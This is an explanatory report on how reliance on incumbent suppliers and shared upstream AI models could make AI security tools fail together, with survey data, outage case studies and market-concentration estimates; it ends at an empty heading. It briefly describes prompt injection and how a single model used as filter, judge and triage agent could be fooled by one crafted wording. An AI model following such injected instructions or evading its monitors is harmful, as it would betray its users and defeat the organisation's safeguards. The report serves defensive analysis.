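# Vendor Lock-in and Shared Failure in AI Security Tools

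## What AI defensive tools are and why shared suppliers might matter

AI defensive tools are products that use artificial intelligence to protect computer systems, or that protect an AI system from attack, misuse or its own errors. An organisation can buy one from a new supplier, but adding it to an existing contract with a security, cloud or AI supplier is usually less work. If most organisations do this, a few suppliers could end up defending a large share of the world's computers, and a mistake or break-in at one of them could weaken many organisations' defences at once.

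### Three groups of tools

The oldest group defends ordinary laptops, servers and networks, and the software that runs on them. Much of this work starts with an endpoint agent, a small program on each computer that helps to detect and block attacks. According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, the agent typically records data such as running processes, configuration changes, network connections, file downloads and user behaviour. The agent sends these records to a central database, usually in the cloud, where software looks for signs of an attack and can respond automatically.

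Detection software produces far more alerts than people can investigate, so somebody has to decide which to close and which to pass to a specialist. This is alert triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day for analysts working at scale, with only a negligible fraction turning out to be real compromises. Closing the wrong alert is costly because nobody may look at it again. Suppliers now sell AI agents for the job. Such an agent combines a large language model (LLM), which can interpret text and code, with tools for searching a company's records. It starts from one alert, looks up what else happened around that time, and closes or escalates the alert. Charlotte AI, from the American security company CrowdStrike, is an example. Anthropic's *AI-native Cybersecurity Platform* describes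 it as a security analyst that triages detections and filters out false positives. (Anthropic develops the Claude models, on which Charlotte AI partly runs.)

AI can also look for weaknesses before an attacker does. Red Agent, from the security company Wiz, attacks a customer's own web applications, chaining steps together and adapting to the server's responses as a human tester would, according to Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026).

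The next group of tools secures AI systems themselves, such as a staff chatbot or an AI agent that reads email and moves files. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Some tools screen text for such instructions, and others control what an agent may do. An administrator setting up an agent in Microsoft's Security Copilot either creates a dedicated identity for it or lets it inherit the credentials of the person configuring it. That choice determines which data the agent can reach. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do much more with a senior engineer's credentials than with an identity that has narrow permissions.

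The remaining group is safety tooling for models. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses a text, a piece of code or a proposed action. A monitor watches a system while it works and raises an alarm or stops the system. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, for example, includes an LLM judge. One agent proposes to close or escalate an alert, another challenges the proposal, and a third, called the Judge, weighs both against the evidence. The Judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searching.

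These groups describe jobs, and one product may do several of them. CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* describes buffers in Charlotte AI between a language model's raw output and the analyst, because models sometimes make claims that the source data contradict. A customer who buys Charlotte AI for triage therefore also gets guardrails. Vendors are also moving into more than one group. SentinelOne, which became known for endpoint security, says it offers integrations that apply a company's policies to the prompts its staff send to Claude. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that discovery tools, prompt filters and guardrails each cover only part of what is needed to secure an agent.

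### The layers of one product

A security company usually assembles its product from other companies' parts, though the buyer sees a single product. *CrowdStrike’s Charlotte AI*, by Reed and Ray, describes the parts of one such product. An analyst might ask Charlotte AI how exposed their company is to the flaws that a particular criminal group exploits. CrowdStrike's own platform, Falcon, holds data from the customer's machines. Software converts text into lists of numbers that capture its meaning, and a search over those lists retrieves the records closest to the question. Charlotte AI then passes the records to a large model from Anthropic, Meta or Mistral, which drafts the answer. Amazon's cloud hosts the storage, the search and the systems that run the models. Those systems rely on open-source libraries, which are free, publicly available code that thousands of other products may also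 use.

| Layer | In Charlotte AI | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's software | CrowdStrike's Falcon platform | A faulty update stops the tool or the computer |
| AI model | Models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others | The model misjudges an attack, or its provider withdraws it |
| Open-source libraries | OpenSearch, and model-serving libraries such as vLLM | An attacker slips malicious code into the library |
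| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | An outage makes the service unreachable |

Everything in the table below the vendor's own software is an upstream component: a model, library or cloud service on which several suppliers build.

The AI models used in these tools change quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in April that it was integrating Claude Opus 4.7 across Falcon, whose architecture already combined several outside models with CrowdStrike's own. Parts of Charlotte AI also use open models from the chipmaker Nvidia, which CrowdStrike can now access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on AI models. A product that uses several models may survive the loss of one, but only if another can take over the same task, so using a different model for each task provides no backup.

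Two products with different names can share any of these layers. On the day of CrowdStrike's Opus announcement, its competitor Palo Alto Networks published *Enhancing AI-Driven Defense with Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), which announced its own service using the same model. A few weeks later, Anthropic described offerings from those two companies, Wiz, TrendAI and several consultancies, and said they all ran on "the same underlying Opus capability". Elastic, another security supplier, uses Claude to analyse alerts, according to Anthropic's *Powered by Claude*. A company that bought Elastic's tool as a second opinion on Charlotte AI might therefore be consulting the same model twice. Microsoft's Security Copilot would give it a different model family, since that product is based on OpenAI's technology.

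Even then, there might be some overlap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats sharing as a matter of degree, with dimensions that can overlap separately. Models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same public code. One model may have been made by further training another. Two tools may use different models but the same surrounding software, and so have the same configuration flaw. Engineering standards usually judge independence at the level of the organisation, by whether the people who check a system are technically, managerially and financially separate from the people who built it. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three criteria but still license the same model and share its blind spots.

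Two companies can also supply each other's defences. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike, AWS expand partnership revolving around CrowdStrike Falcon and Amazon Bedrock* reports that CrowdStrike builds on Amazon's AI services, while Amazon planned to standardise its own endpoint protection on CrowdStrike's Falcon.

### Lock-in, platforms and monocultures

An incumbent is a supplier with which the buyer already has a contract. Leaving an incumbent involves switching costs, which are the money, work and risk of changing supplier, apart from the new product's price. A company leaving CrowdStrike's Falcon, for instance, has to remove one agent from every computer and install another, rewrite the searches its analysts saved in CrowdStrike's query language, and accept a period in which nobody knows the new system well. A buyer is locked in when such costs keep it with a supplier it would not choose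 afresh. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that lock-in hinders customers from moving when another supplier becomes more efficient. A buyer who renews because the product is still the best available is not locked in, but sales figures can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Platforms make the distinction harder to draw. A platform is a bundle of security products from one supplier that share an interface and data. Adding a module takes the customer little effort, since the agent is already on every machine and the data are in place. Each added module is also one more product to replace if the customer leaves the supplier.

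The word monoculture comes from farming and biology. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a workshop report for the US Air Force, applies it to an environment where most systems run apparently identical software components and therefore share vulnerabilities. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) had already criticised Microsoft's dominance of the desktop on these grounds. For AI defensive tools, it is more useful to look at organisations than at individual systems, so a monoculture here means a group of organisations that depend on the same product or component and can therefore fail from the same cause. A monoculture may exist at one layer and not at another. For example, ten firms with ten different security vendors form a monoculture if all ten vendors use the same model.

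A monoculture can cause harm without a sudden disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions taken together can get worse, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one available to each of them alone. Still, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture based on a quick analogy with crops. The warning also applies to security software. A farmer cannot cure a blighted field overnight, but a supplier can sometimes send a fix to every customer within hours because they all run the same software.

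### Failure across organisations and failure within one

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, if two safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, about one attack in a hundred will get past both. If five in a hundred get past both, their failures are correlated.

Correlation can appear at two levels. One is across organisations, where many firms can go down or become exposed together because they share a supplier, even if they have no dealings with each other. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, which exposed many firms at once.

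Within one organisation, correlation means that several safeguards miss the same attack. Security engineers usually practise defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as multiple independent and overlapping layers, arranged so that if one fails the others still work. How much protection this gives depends on how independent the layers are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, that happens one time in ten, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

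A company might use the same model to filter incoming email, judge the actions its AI agent proposes, and triage the resulting alerts. An attacker who finds wording that the model mistakes for harmless might then get past all three checks. This could happen without an outage at any supplier, and other companies might not notice anything.

Reducing the risk of shared failure within each organization may not reduce it across organizations, and the reverse is also true. Suppose every bank in a country buys the same three safeguards, which have nothing in common with each other. Each bank is well defended in depth, but one faulty update can still hit all the banks at once. If instead each bank buys everything from a single supplier, and no two banks pick the same one, a national failure becomes unlikely, but several of a bank's safeguards may have the same blind spot.

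### The claim in four links

The worry about shared suppliers is really a chain of four claims:

1. Buyers of AI defensive tools favour incumbents.
2. That preference concentrates supply in a few providers, among security vendors or further upstream.
3. Concentrated supply makes failures coincide, across organisations or within them.
4. Failures that coincide do more harm than the same number of failures scattered over time and place.

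Each step in this argument could be wrong independently of the others. Buyers may shop around, particularly for tools that their existing suppliers do not yet make well. The existing supplier also may not be a security company. For example, CrowdStrike now sells Falcon through a marketplace where Anthropic's customers can pay with money they have already committed to spend with Anthropic.

A preference for incumbents does not necessarily concentrate supply. Loyal customers preserve whatever pattern of supply they started with, so a varied pattern stays varied. Concentration can also arise without loyalty, because rival vendors that each test the available models and choose the best may all choose the same one. High concentration at the model layer would therefore not show that buyers' habits had caused it.

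Tools can share components without failing together, so claims of shared failure need separate evidence. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether building different systems on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, makes them fail the same people. Sharing a model did not always have this effect, and the result depended significantly on how developers adapted the model. A supplier can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing updates to a few customers first. Conversely, tools with no supplier in common may still miss the same attack because it is hard for any tool to detect.

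If a hundred hospitals each lose their defensive tool on one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, about one hospital is unprotected on an average day. If they all share one tool that fails everywhere at once, all of them are unprotected on one day in a hundred and none on the other ninety-nine. The number of unprotected hospital-days is the same, but the shared failure does more harm if hospitals normally cover for one another, if repair crews are scarce, or if attackers can exploit a hundred openings as easily as one. This comparison assumes that the shared tool fails as often as separate ones would. A large supplier with better engineers might fail less often, and sharing would then be worse overall only if its rarer failures did more harm than the many small failures it prevented.

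## Why buyers extend the suppliers they already have

Suppose a company with 5,000 computers wants an AI agent to triage its security alerts. Its endpoint security supplier sells one as an add-on, and a startup sells one that did better in a trial and costs less. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the company's defences, must choose between them. Nearly all the costs that neither supplier quotes favour the add-on.

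### The steps of a purchase

A security tool has access to sensitive records, so lawyers and security staff normally examine a new supplier before anyone signs. They ask where it stores data, which subcontractors it uses and what it would owe the customer after a breach. The existing supplier passed this review years ago, and its add-on may need only an amendment to the contract.

The startup's tool is also harder to install, because the incumbent's agent already runs on all 5,000 machines. The startup can add a second agent, which takes work and may slow the machines, or it can read alerts through the incumbent's interface, which makes it depend on a competitor for its data.

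A triage agent needs a baseline of normal activity at a particular company, which takes months of stored records to build. The incumbent supplier keeps those records in its own database and format. Analysts have also written detection rules and exceptions over the years, such as a note that one server always runs odd-looking scripts on Sunday nights. To switch tools, somebody has to translate all of this for the new one, and a mistake may silence a real alert without anyone noticing.

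Staff have also built their working habits around the product. SiliconANGLE's *From product to platform* (2025) reports that 81% of CrowdStrike's customers indicated that leaving would not be easy. SiliconANGLE considers the procedures and skills that customers have built around the product a bigger obstacle than replacing the agents. (Many of the companies that SiliconANGLE covers also sponsor it.)

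The add-on is also easier to pay for, because it may come in a bundle the company already buys or go on an existing bill. *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, gives easy integration and a single bill as the reasons buyers choose AI security tools from the large cloud companies. Price may matter less than the work saved, though. Futurum's *Cybersecurity Buyers Prioritize Integration Over Cost Savings* (2026), a study of buyers choosing between platforms and specialised products, found that integration came first.

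Finally, choosing a widely used supplier helps protect a CISO from blame. If a little-known supplier fails, the CISO has to explain why the company picked it, but a supplier that half the industry uses looks like a reasonable choice even after it fails, because the CISO's peers are in the same trouble. A CISO therefore has a personal reason to prefer failing along with everyone else, even if scattered failures would be better for the industry. Some buyers look to a startup's investors for reassurance. CTech's *CISOs to pour 2026 budgets into AI as cybersecurity priorities shift* describes a survey by the cybersecurity fund Glilot Capital in which 63.5% of security chiefs said it mattered which venture capital firms had backed a startup.

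### How a better and cheaper entrant can lose

The economist Paul Klemperer, who developed much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s, divided them into the cost of making the change, the cost of learning to use the new product, and costs that sellers create deliberately, such as a loyalty discount that the customer loses by leaving. A buyer switches only if the new product's total advantage over the buyer's planning period exceeds these one-off costs combined.

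Here is how that might work out for the company with 5,000 computers, with invented figures and a three-year contract:

| | Incumbent's add-on | Startup's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and staff time saved, per year | $300,000 | $340,000 |
| Price per year | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Benefit minus price, over three years | $600,000 | $780,000 |
| One-off cost of review, installation, rules and training | $20,000 | $250,000 |
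| Net benefit | $580,000 | $530,000 |

Although the startup's tool is better and cheaper, switching to it would leave the buyer $50,000 worse off over three years. Over four years the buyer would come out $10,000 ahead, but AI products change so fast that few buyers would count on using one for that long. The incumbent could therefore raise its price by about $16,000 a year, or let its product's value to the buyer fall by the same amount, and still make the sale.

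Bundling makes it harder for the startup to compete. Suppose the company already pays for the add-on as part of a larger package, so using it costs nothing extra. The add-on is then worth $300,000 a year to the company, while the startup's tool is worth $260,000 after its price. The startup loses even if moving is free. To win, it would have to charge less than $40,000, half its original price, and even less if the company has to pay for installation.

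A company that adds a startup's tool and keeps its old supplier has not switched. Economists call the extra cost of dealing with several suppliers a shopping cost, and it enters the company's calculation in the same way as a switching cost. The company in the example is right to count installation and training, since both cost money. Any harm its choice does comes from many companies making the same sensible decision and ending up with the same supplier.

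Farrell and Klemperer describe how firms use introductory offers and price wars to win customers who are not yet tied to a supplier, expecting to profit from them later. In principle, the early bargain can make up for the high prices that follow, but Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs more often weaken competition and add to the incumbent's advantage. Even a fair price overall does little about shared failure, because a discount doesn't make a buyer's defences any different from its neighbours'.

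The theory also suggests that a startup has a much better chance if the incumbent has no comparable product, because the buyer then compares the startup's product with having nothing. This fits BCG's description of AI security startups as specialists that win where incumbents have gaps.

### What buyers say

Many organisations have not yet bought anything new to secure their AI systems. Pentera (2026), which sells security testing, found that organisations mostly protect these systems with older controls rather than specialised tools. BCG asked 70 respondents about specific controls, and fewer than a fifth used software to detect prompt injection.

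BCG and the research firm GLG surveyed 302 CISOs in March 2026 about whose AI security tools they were using. Of these, 64% used frontier AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, 63% used "platform incumbents" such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, 39% used the large cloud companies, 29% used AI security startups and 19% had built something in-house around a model. The shares add up to 214%, so respondents used about two kinds of provider on average.

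These figures are weaker evidence of loyalty than they look. BCG used "incumbent" for a large, established vendor, whether or not the respondent had bought from it before, so a company that left one big vendor for another would still count as choosing an incumbent. BCG also describes the labs as mainly a complement to security-specific tools, so their narrow lead doesn't mean they are displacing security vendors. BCG wrote in an accompanying article that CISOs "prefer" the labs, but the chart only shows what CISOs use.

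An earlier survey by the same two firms addressed the question more directly. Holstege, O’Niell and colleagues (2025), in *AI Creates New Cyber Risks. It Can Help Resolve Them, Too*, reported on more than 300 CISOs. Most of their organisations planned to get generative AI security features from existing vendors instead of startups, and half expected to do so within their current budget. This would make sense if the features come with products they already use. The features may not stay cheap, however, because by 2026, according to BCG, incumbents were asking customers to pay more for them.

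In other surveys, buyers were asked directly whether they prefer platforms, and the results differ widely. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) comes from Darktrace, which sells a security platform, and *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025) comes from the venture firm Team8. Glilot Capital asked a similar question in the survey that CTech covered. ETR (Enterprise Technology Research, 2026), which sells market research to technology companies and investors, asked how many vendors organisations expected to have.

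| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 1,540 security staff and managers in 14 countries | Does your organisation prefer new capabilities that belong to a broader platform over individual products? | 93% agreed, up from 87% a year earlier |
| Team8 | More than 110 security leaders | Best product for each job, or platform consolidation? | 60% preferred the best product for each job |
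| Glilot Capital, in CTech | "Dozens" of senior security executives | What is your vendor strategy? | 34.9% best product in each category, 33.3% fewer vendors, 6.3% two or three broad platforms |
| ETR | 517 security-focused technology leaders | Do you expect to have more vendors? | 35% did, down from 51% in 2024 |

Darktrace, which sells a platform, found overwhelming demand for platforms, and the two investors in startups found much more demand for specialised products. This pattern could arise without anyone cheating. A venture firm's contacts are likely to include many security chiefs who enjoy trying new products. The wording of the question also matters, because Darktrace asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and they could agree without giving anything up. Few people would object to products that work together if nobody mentions a higher price or a weaker product. Darktrace's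 question also doesn't specify whose platform it is, so a respondent who wanted to replace every current supplier with another company's platform could agree.

When Darktrace asked respondents about their priorities for defending against AI-powered attacks, the answers were more mixed. Only 31% chose consolidating their security products, while 65% wanted to add AI tools to supplement what they had. Futurum similarly found that more organisations planned to add vendors than to consolidate, even though platform use was growing.

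The Glilot result comes from very few people. CTech gives no exact number, but the published percentages fit a sample of 63, in which 34.9% would be 22 people. Even if those 63 were a random sample of CISOs, which they surely weren't, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The survey therefore cannot show whether more CISOs prefer choosing the best product or reducing the number of vendors.

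The publisher Foundry surveyed 641 security executives, managers and professionals for its *Security Priorities study*. *Top 10 vendors for AI-enabled security*, daily.dev's summary of a ranking by Foundry's magazine CSO, reports that Cisco, Microsoft and Google led the field and that established vendors ranked well ahead of startups. Respondents valued a proven record and easy integration. But people can only rate companies they have heard of, so a ranking like this partly measures fame.

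ETR asked which vendors organisations would prioritise if they rebuilt their security from scratch, which comes closer to testing lock-in. Microsoft came first, followed by CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. This counts against lock-in if the respondents were already customers. But their answers may also reflect familiarity, since someone who has used Microsoft's products for ten years may find it hard to imagine starting with anything else.

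In a later edition of Foundry's *Security Priorities Study*, 66% of security decision-makers said they had replaced, or were replacing, at least one vendor's tool with an AI-powered one built in-house, which seems to contradict the idea that buyers are loyal. BCG's figure for in-house tools was only 19%, but BCG asked where organisations got their AI security tools, whereas replacing one small tool would count in Foundry's survey. If buyers are leaving vendors on this scale, switching costs are lower than the theory suggests, perhaps because AI has made it cheaper to write software. But many of these in-house tools presumably run on a model from one of the big labs, so a company that drops a security vendor may end up depending on the same lab as other companies.

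Repeated surveys are probably most useful for showing change, because a sponsor's slant that stays the same from year to year should largely cancel out. The rise from 87% to 93% in Darktrace's surveys and the fall from 51% to 35% in ETR's both suggest a move towards fewer suppliers. Buyers' reactions to a supplier's failure are a better guide to how strongly they hold these preferences.

### What customers did after two failures

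On the day of CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, ETR contacted 100 CrowdStrike customers. The outage had affected 96 of them. According to SiliconANGLE, 44% said they were likely to replace CrowdStrike, and 58% said they would reconsider plans to consolidate around it. By April 2025, only 10% had firm plans to replace it, and another 24% were still thinking about it.

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. Gross retention is the share of last year's recurring revenue that a supplier keeps, not counting extra sales to the same customers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CrowdStrike's gross retention was over 97% in the first full quarter after the outage, down less than half a percentage point. CrowdStrike (2025) reported 97% the following June, and the company announced an increase in August 2026.

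Gross retention can hide a lot of unhappiness, because a customer in the first year of a three-year contract counts as retained however angry it is. CrowdStrike's net retention, which also counts what existing customers add, fell further than its gross retention. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* reports a drop from 119% to 112% in the financial year of the outage. Customers mostly stayed, but for a time they bought fewer additions.

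To keep them, CrowdStrike also offered a package of steep discounts, credits and extra support, often through Falcon Flex, a licence that lets customers start using further modules as they need them. SiliconANGLE describes this as a deliberate attempt to turn a crisis into growth. On the November 2024 earnings call, the company said customers were using the package and Flex to increase their long-term spending and use of Falcon (MarketBeat, 2024). So CrowdStrike compensated some customers for a product failure by giving them more of its products, each of which makes leaving harder. Two years later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reported that customers consolidating through Flex had driven a 58% rise in new recurring revenue.

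None of this proves lock-in. Suppose 97 of a supplier's 100 customers renew. All 97 may think the product is the best available. Or 50 of them may think a rival's product is worth $60,000 a year more, but would have to spend $230,000 to switch, as in the earlier example. Over a three-year contract the better product would be worth only $180,000 more, so they would stay, and the retention figure would be the same. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, prefers the first explanation. CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that he cited the research firm Gartner, which gave CrowdStrike its highest ranking for endpoint protection even after the outage.

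New customers are a better test because they have not yet invested in the product, and many have to pay to leave another supplier. In the 2025 ETR data that SiliconANGLE reports, about 7% of some 400 CrowdStrike customers were new, and in August 2026 CrowdStrike reported record new recurring revenue from first-time customers. Those buyers knew about the outage when they chose CrowdStrike, so its quality, or at least its reputation, must explain part of its success.

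SolarWinds, which sells network-monitoring software, looks more like a case of lock-in. In the first quarter of 2021, soon after the attack through its updates became public, 87% of customers renewed their maintenance contracts, compared with a historical rate of over 90%, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. Licence revenue, however, fell by 32.7%. We would expect this gap if existing customers found it hard to leave while others hesitated to buy. But subscription revenue rose by 16.4% in the same quarter, so some buyers may have chosen subscriptions instead of licences.

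SolarWinds's renewal rate fell from 92% to 88% in the year after the attack (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so the share of customers who did not renew rose by half, from 8% to 12%. The renewal rate then recovered to 93% at the end of 2022 and 96% at the end of 2023, higher than before the attack, according to MarketBeat's *SolarWinds Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. When CRN wrote about the company in 2021, only the email security company Mimecast had publicly announced that it was leaving. It moved to a Cisco product after the attackers used SolarWinds's software to compromise one of Mimecast's security certificates.

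Both cases suggest that fear of losing customers gives a supplier only a modest reason to prevent a shared failure. After a big failure, each company gave discounts or lost some sales, but it still had most of its customers a year later.

### Microsoft's free upgrades for US agencies

The news organisation ProPublica reported a case in which Microsoft appears to have put the theory of switching costs into practice. Many US federal employees used a Microsoft licence called G3. Microsoft's advanced security tools came with the G5 licence, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher. Agencies had declined to upgrade for years, partly because they already bought some of the same functions from other vendors.

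The SolarWinds attackers also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and after the attack members of Congress criticised Microsoft for charging extra for basic security. The company then offered agencies a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that fewer agencies took up the offer than the company had hoped.

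Microsoft's next offer was more successful. At a White House summit in August 2021, it pledged $150 million in technical services to improve the government's security. Agencies could use the G5 security features free for up to a year, and Microsoft would send consultants to install them and train the staff. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, told ProPublica that without such help, customers may ignore even a free product because installing it and retraining people are such a nuisance. The contrast with Advanced Audit supports this, although the second offer also included more tools and had the White House behind it.

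Former Microsoft sales staff told ProPublica that they expected the upgrades to be permanent because few agencies would want to undo the consultants' work when the free period ended. A Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying. According to the former staff, all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every military branch, started paying for G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023.

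Salespeople also encouraged agencies to drop competing products. They argued that agencies were already paying for the same functions in G5, so paying twice wasted public money. As in the earlier bundle example, a rival had to beat a product that cost nothing extra to use. Sondhi said one upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

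Microsoft denies that it trapped agencies. Faehl said the company's only aim was to meet an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other vendors, and that Microsoft had no guarantee they would renew. Faehl also said that agencies kept the upgrades because they worked well, and that competitors should ask why their own products did worse. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said of Microsoft's product that "we knew it worked".

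ProPublica's sources have their own interests. Most were anonymous former employees, and Sondhi now works for Trellix. Their accounts are good evidence of what Microsoft's sales teams intended, but weaker evidence of why agencies renewed. The agencies' earlier refusal to pay doesn't show why they renewed either, because the SolarWinds attack, which Faehl called "a wakeup call", could have changed their minds about what they needed. Lock-in and satisfaction may both have contributed, to different degrees at different agencies.

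Trellix and Proofpoint were also incumbents, with contracts, installed software and trained users, but this did not protect them when Microsoft extended its much larger contract, which covered the operating system and office software, into their market. If this case is typical, buyers' loyalty to existing suppliers will not keep the market varied, because the supplier with the broadest contract can use it to replace the others.

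Legal experts also told ProPublica that the offer may have evaded rules on competitive bidding. Microsoft denied this and at first said the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser who spoke with Microsoft, denied giving any approval, and Microsoft then described the conversation as informal. The company has since offered rural hospitals a similar package, free for a year.

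AI companies are now making cheap offers of their own. In 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements under which agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compared these deals with Microsoft's and warned agencies about free products. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are general assistants, not security products, but once an agency has reviewed and connected one of them, the company behind it becomes an incumbent supplier that can later sell the agency defensive tools as an add-on. Leaving may be easier this time, since software can often send the same request to a different company's model with few changes. It will be harder for an agency that has spent a year building its own agents and access rules around one provider.

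## How concentrated the supply is, layer by layer

How concentrated the supply is depends on the layer. Hundreds of companies sell AI defensive tools, though a handful of large ones take much of the money. Far fewer companies supply the models these tools run on, and nobody has counted the suppliers for some layers.

### A measure of concentration

A supplier's market share is its part of all sales in a market, usually measured by revenue. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so one firm with 30% of the market adds 900 points, while thirty firms with 1% each add a total of 30. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

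Regulators use the index to judge competition, but it is also relevant to shared failure. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two dollars picked at random from the market's revenue went to the same supplier. If customers all spend about the same, that is also the chance that two random customers share a supplier. The chance is one in ten at an index of 1,000 and four in ten at 4,000.

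Endpoint protection has the best data of any market for defensive tools. Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of this $18 billion market, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market* (2026). If they split that share equally, they contribute 20² + 20² = 800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The split may be less even, since Microsoft announced that IDC, another research firm, had put Microsoft's share at 28.6% for 2024. That would leave 11.4% for CrowdStrike and raise the pair's contribution to 948 points.

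That leaves 60% of the market. Suppose that the other four companies Gartner ranks as leaders (Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Sophos) have 7% each, and that sixteen smaller firms have 2% each:

| | Leading pair split equally | Microsoft at 28.6% |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike and Microsoft | 800 | 948 |
| Four firms with 7% each (assumed) | 196 | 196 |
| Sixteen firms with 2% each (assumed) | 64 | 64 |
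| HHI | 1,060 | 1,208 |

Even if we assumed that just six firms shared the remaining 60% equally, the index would be between 1,400 and 1,548, still below the guidelines' threshold. Endpoint protection is therefore moderately concentrated, and two randomly chosen dollars spent on it probably go to the same vendor a little more than one time in ten.

The endpoint security market used to be less concentrated. In 2020, Trend Micro led with 10.5%, Microsoft had 7.5%, and the five largest vendors together had 44.1%, according to IDC's *Worldwide Endpoint Security Market Share* (2021). The squares of the eight largest shares add up to about 460. No other firm had more than 3.8%, so the rest could have added at most 160, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index between about 460 and 620. IDC (2023) found that the six largest vendors raised their combined share from 48.7% to 55.2% in a single year.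 Some of the rise since 2020 may be due to differing definitions, because the older figures cover "corporate" endpoint security and Microsoft's 28.6% covers "modern" endpoint security.

Other published figures are hard to reconcile. ResearchAndMarkets' *Endpoint Security Industry Global Report* (2025) puts the five largest vendors' share of 2024 revenue at 55.1% and counts more than 40 competitors. MarketsandMarkets' *Endpoint Security Market* puts the combined share of ten top vendors, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft, at only 31–40%. Gartner puts those two alone at about 40%, so Gartner and MarketsandMarkets must be measuring different markets, or one of them is wrong. Vendors also tend to publicise the rankings they win. CrowdStrike publicised the *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report* for the year to June 2022, in which it led Microsoft by 17.7% to 16.4%. Microsoft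 publicised the later rankings, in which it came first.

IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) calls the market fragmented, with no dominant vendor, and finds that shares vary with customer size. This is good evidence against a monopoly, but it is less reassuring about shared failure. A vendor with 20% of the whole market could have 10% of small shops and 50% of large hospitals, so its overall share would understate the hospitals' exposure.

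### What the index leaves out

A vendor-level HHI doesn't measure shared upstream components, so it can be moderate even when most vendors depend on the same one. If ten security vendors each have 10% of the market, their HHI is 1,000. If six of them build on one company's model, three on a second company's and one on a third's, the HHI at the model layer is 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. Two random customers then have a 10% chance of sharing a vendor but a 46% chance of sharing a model provider.

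The index also doesn't measure concentration across different kinds of product. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, whose products control what users and programs can reach over a network, for about $43.9 billion in stock. When two firms in the same market merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares, so a firm with 20% buying one with 5% adds 200 points. Zscaler's main business is outside endpoint protection, so the deal would barely change the index for that market. Yet a company that uses CrowdStrike to watch its computers and Zscaler to control their connections would have one supplier instead of two.

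CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler and plans to sell both companies' products under a single contract, including to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that do not yet buy from CrowdStrike, according to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*. Its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told Otto "We want to be the operating system of security", but said that customers would not have to use CrowdStrike alone. The deal still needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders, and the companies expect to complete it between August 2027 and January 2028. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, reports that they would start with more than $10 billion in combined annual recurring revenue.

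### How large vendors absorbed the startups

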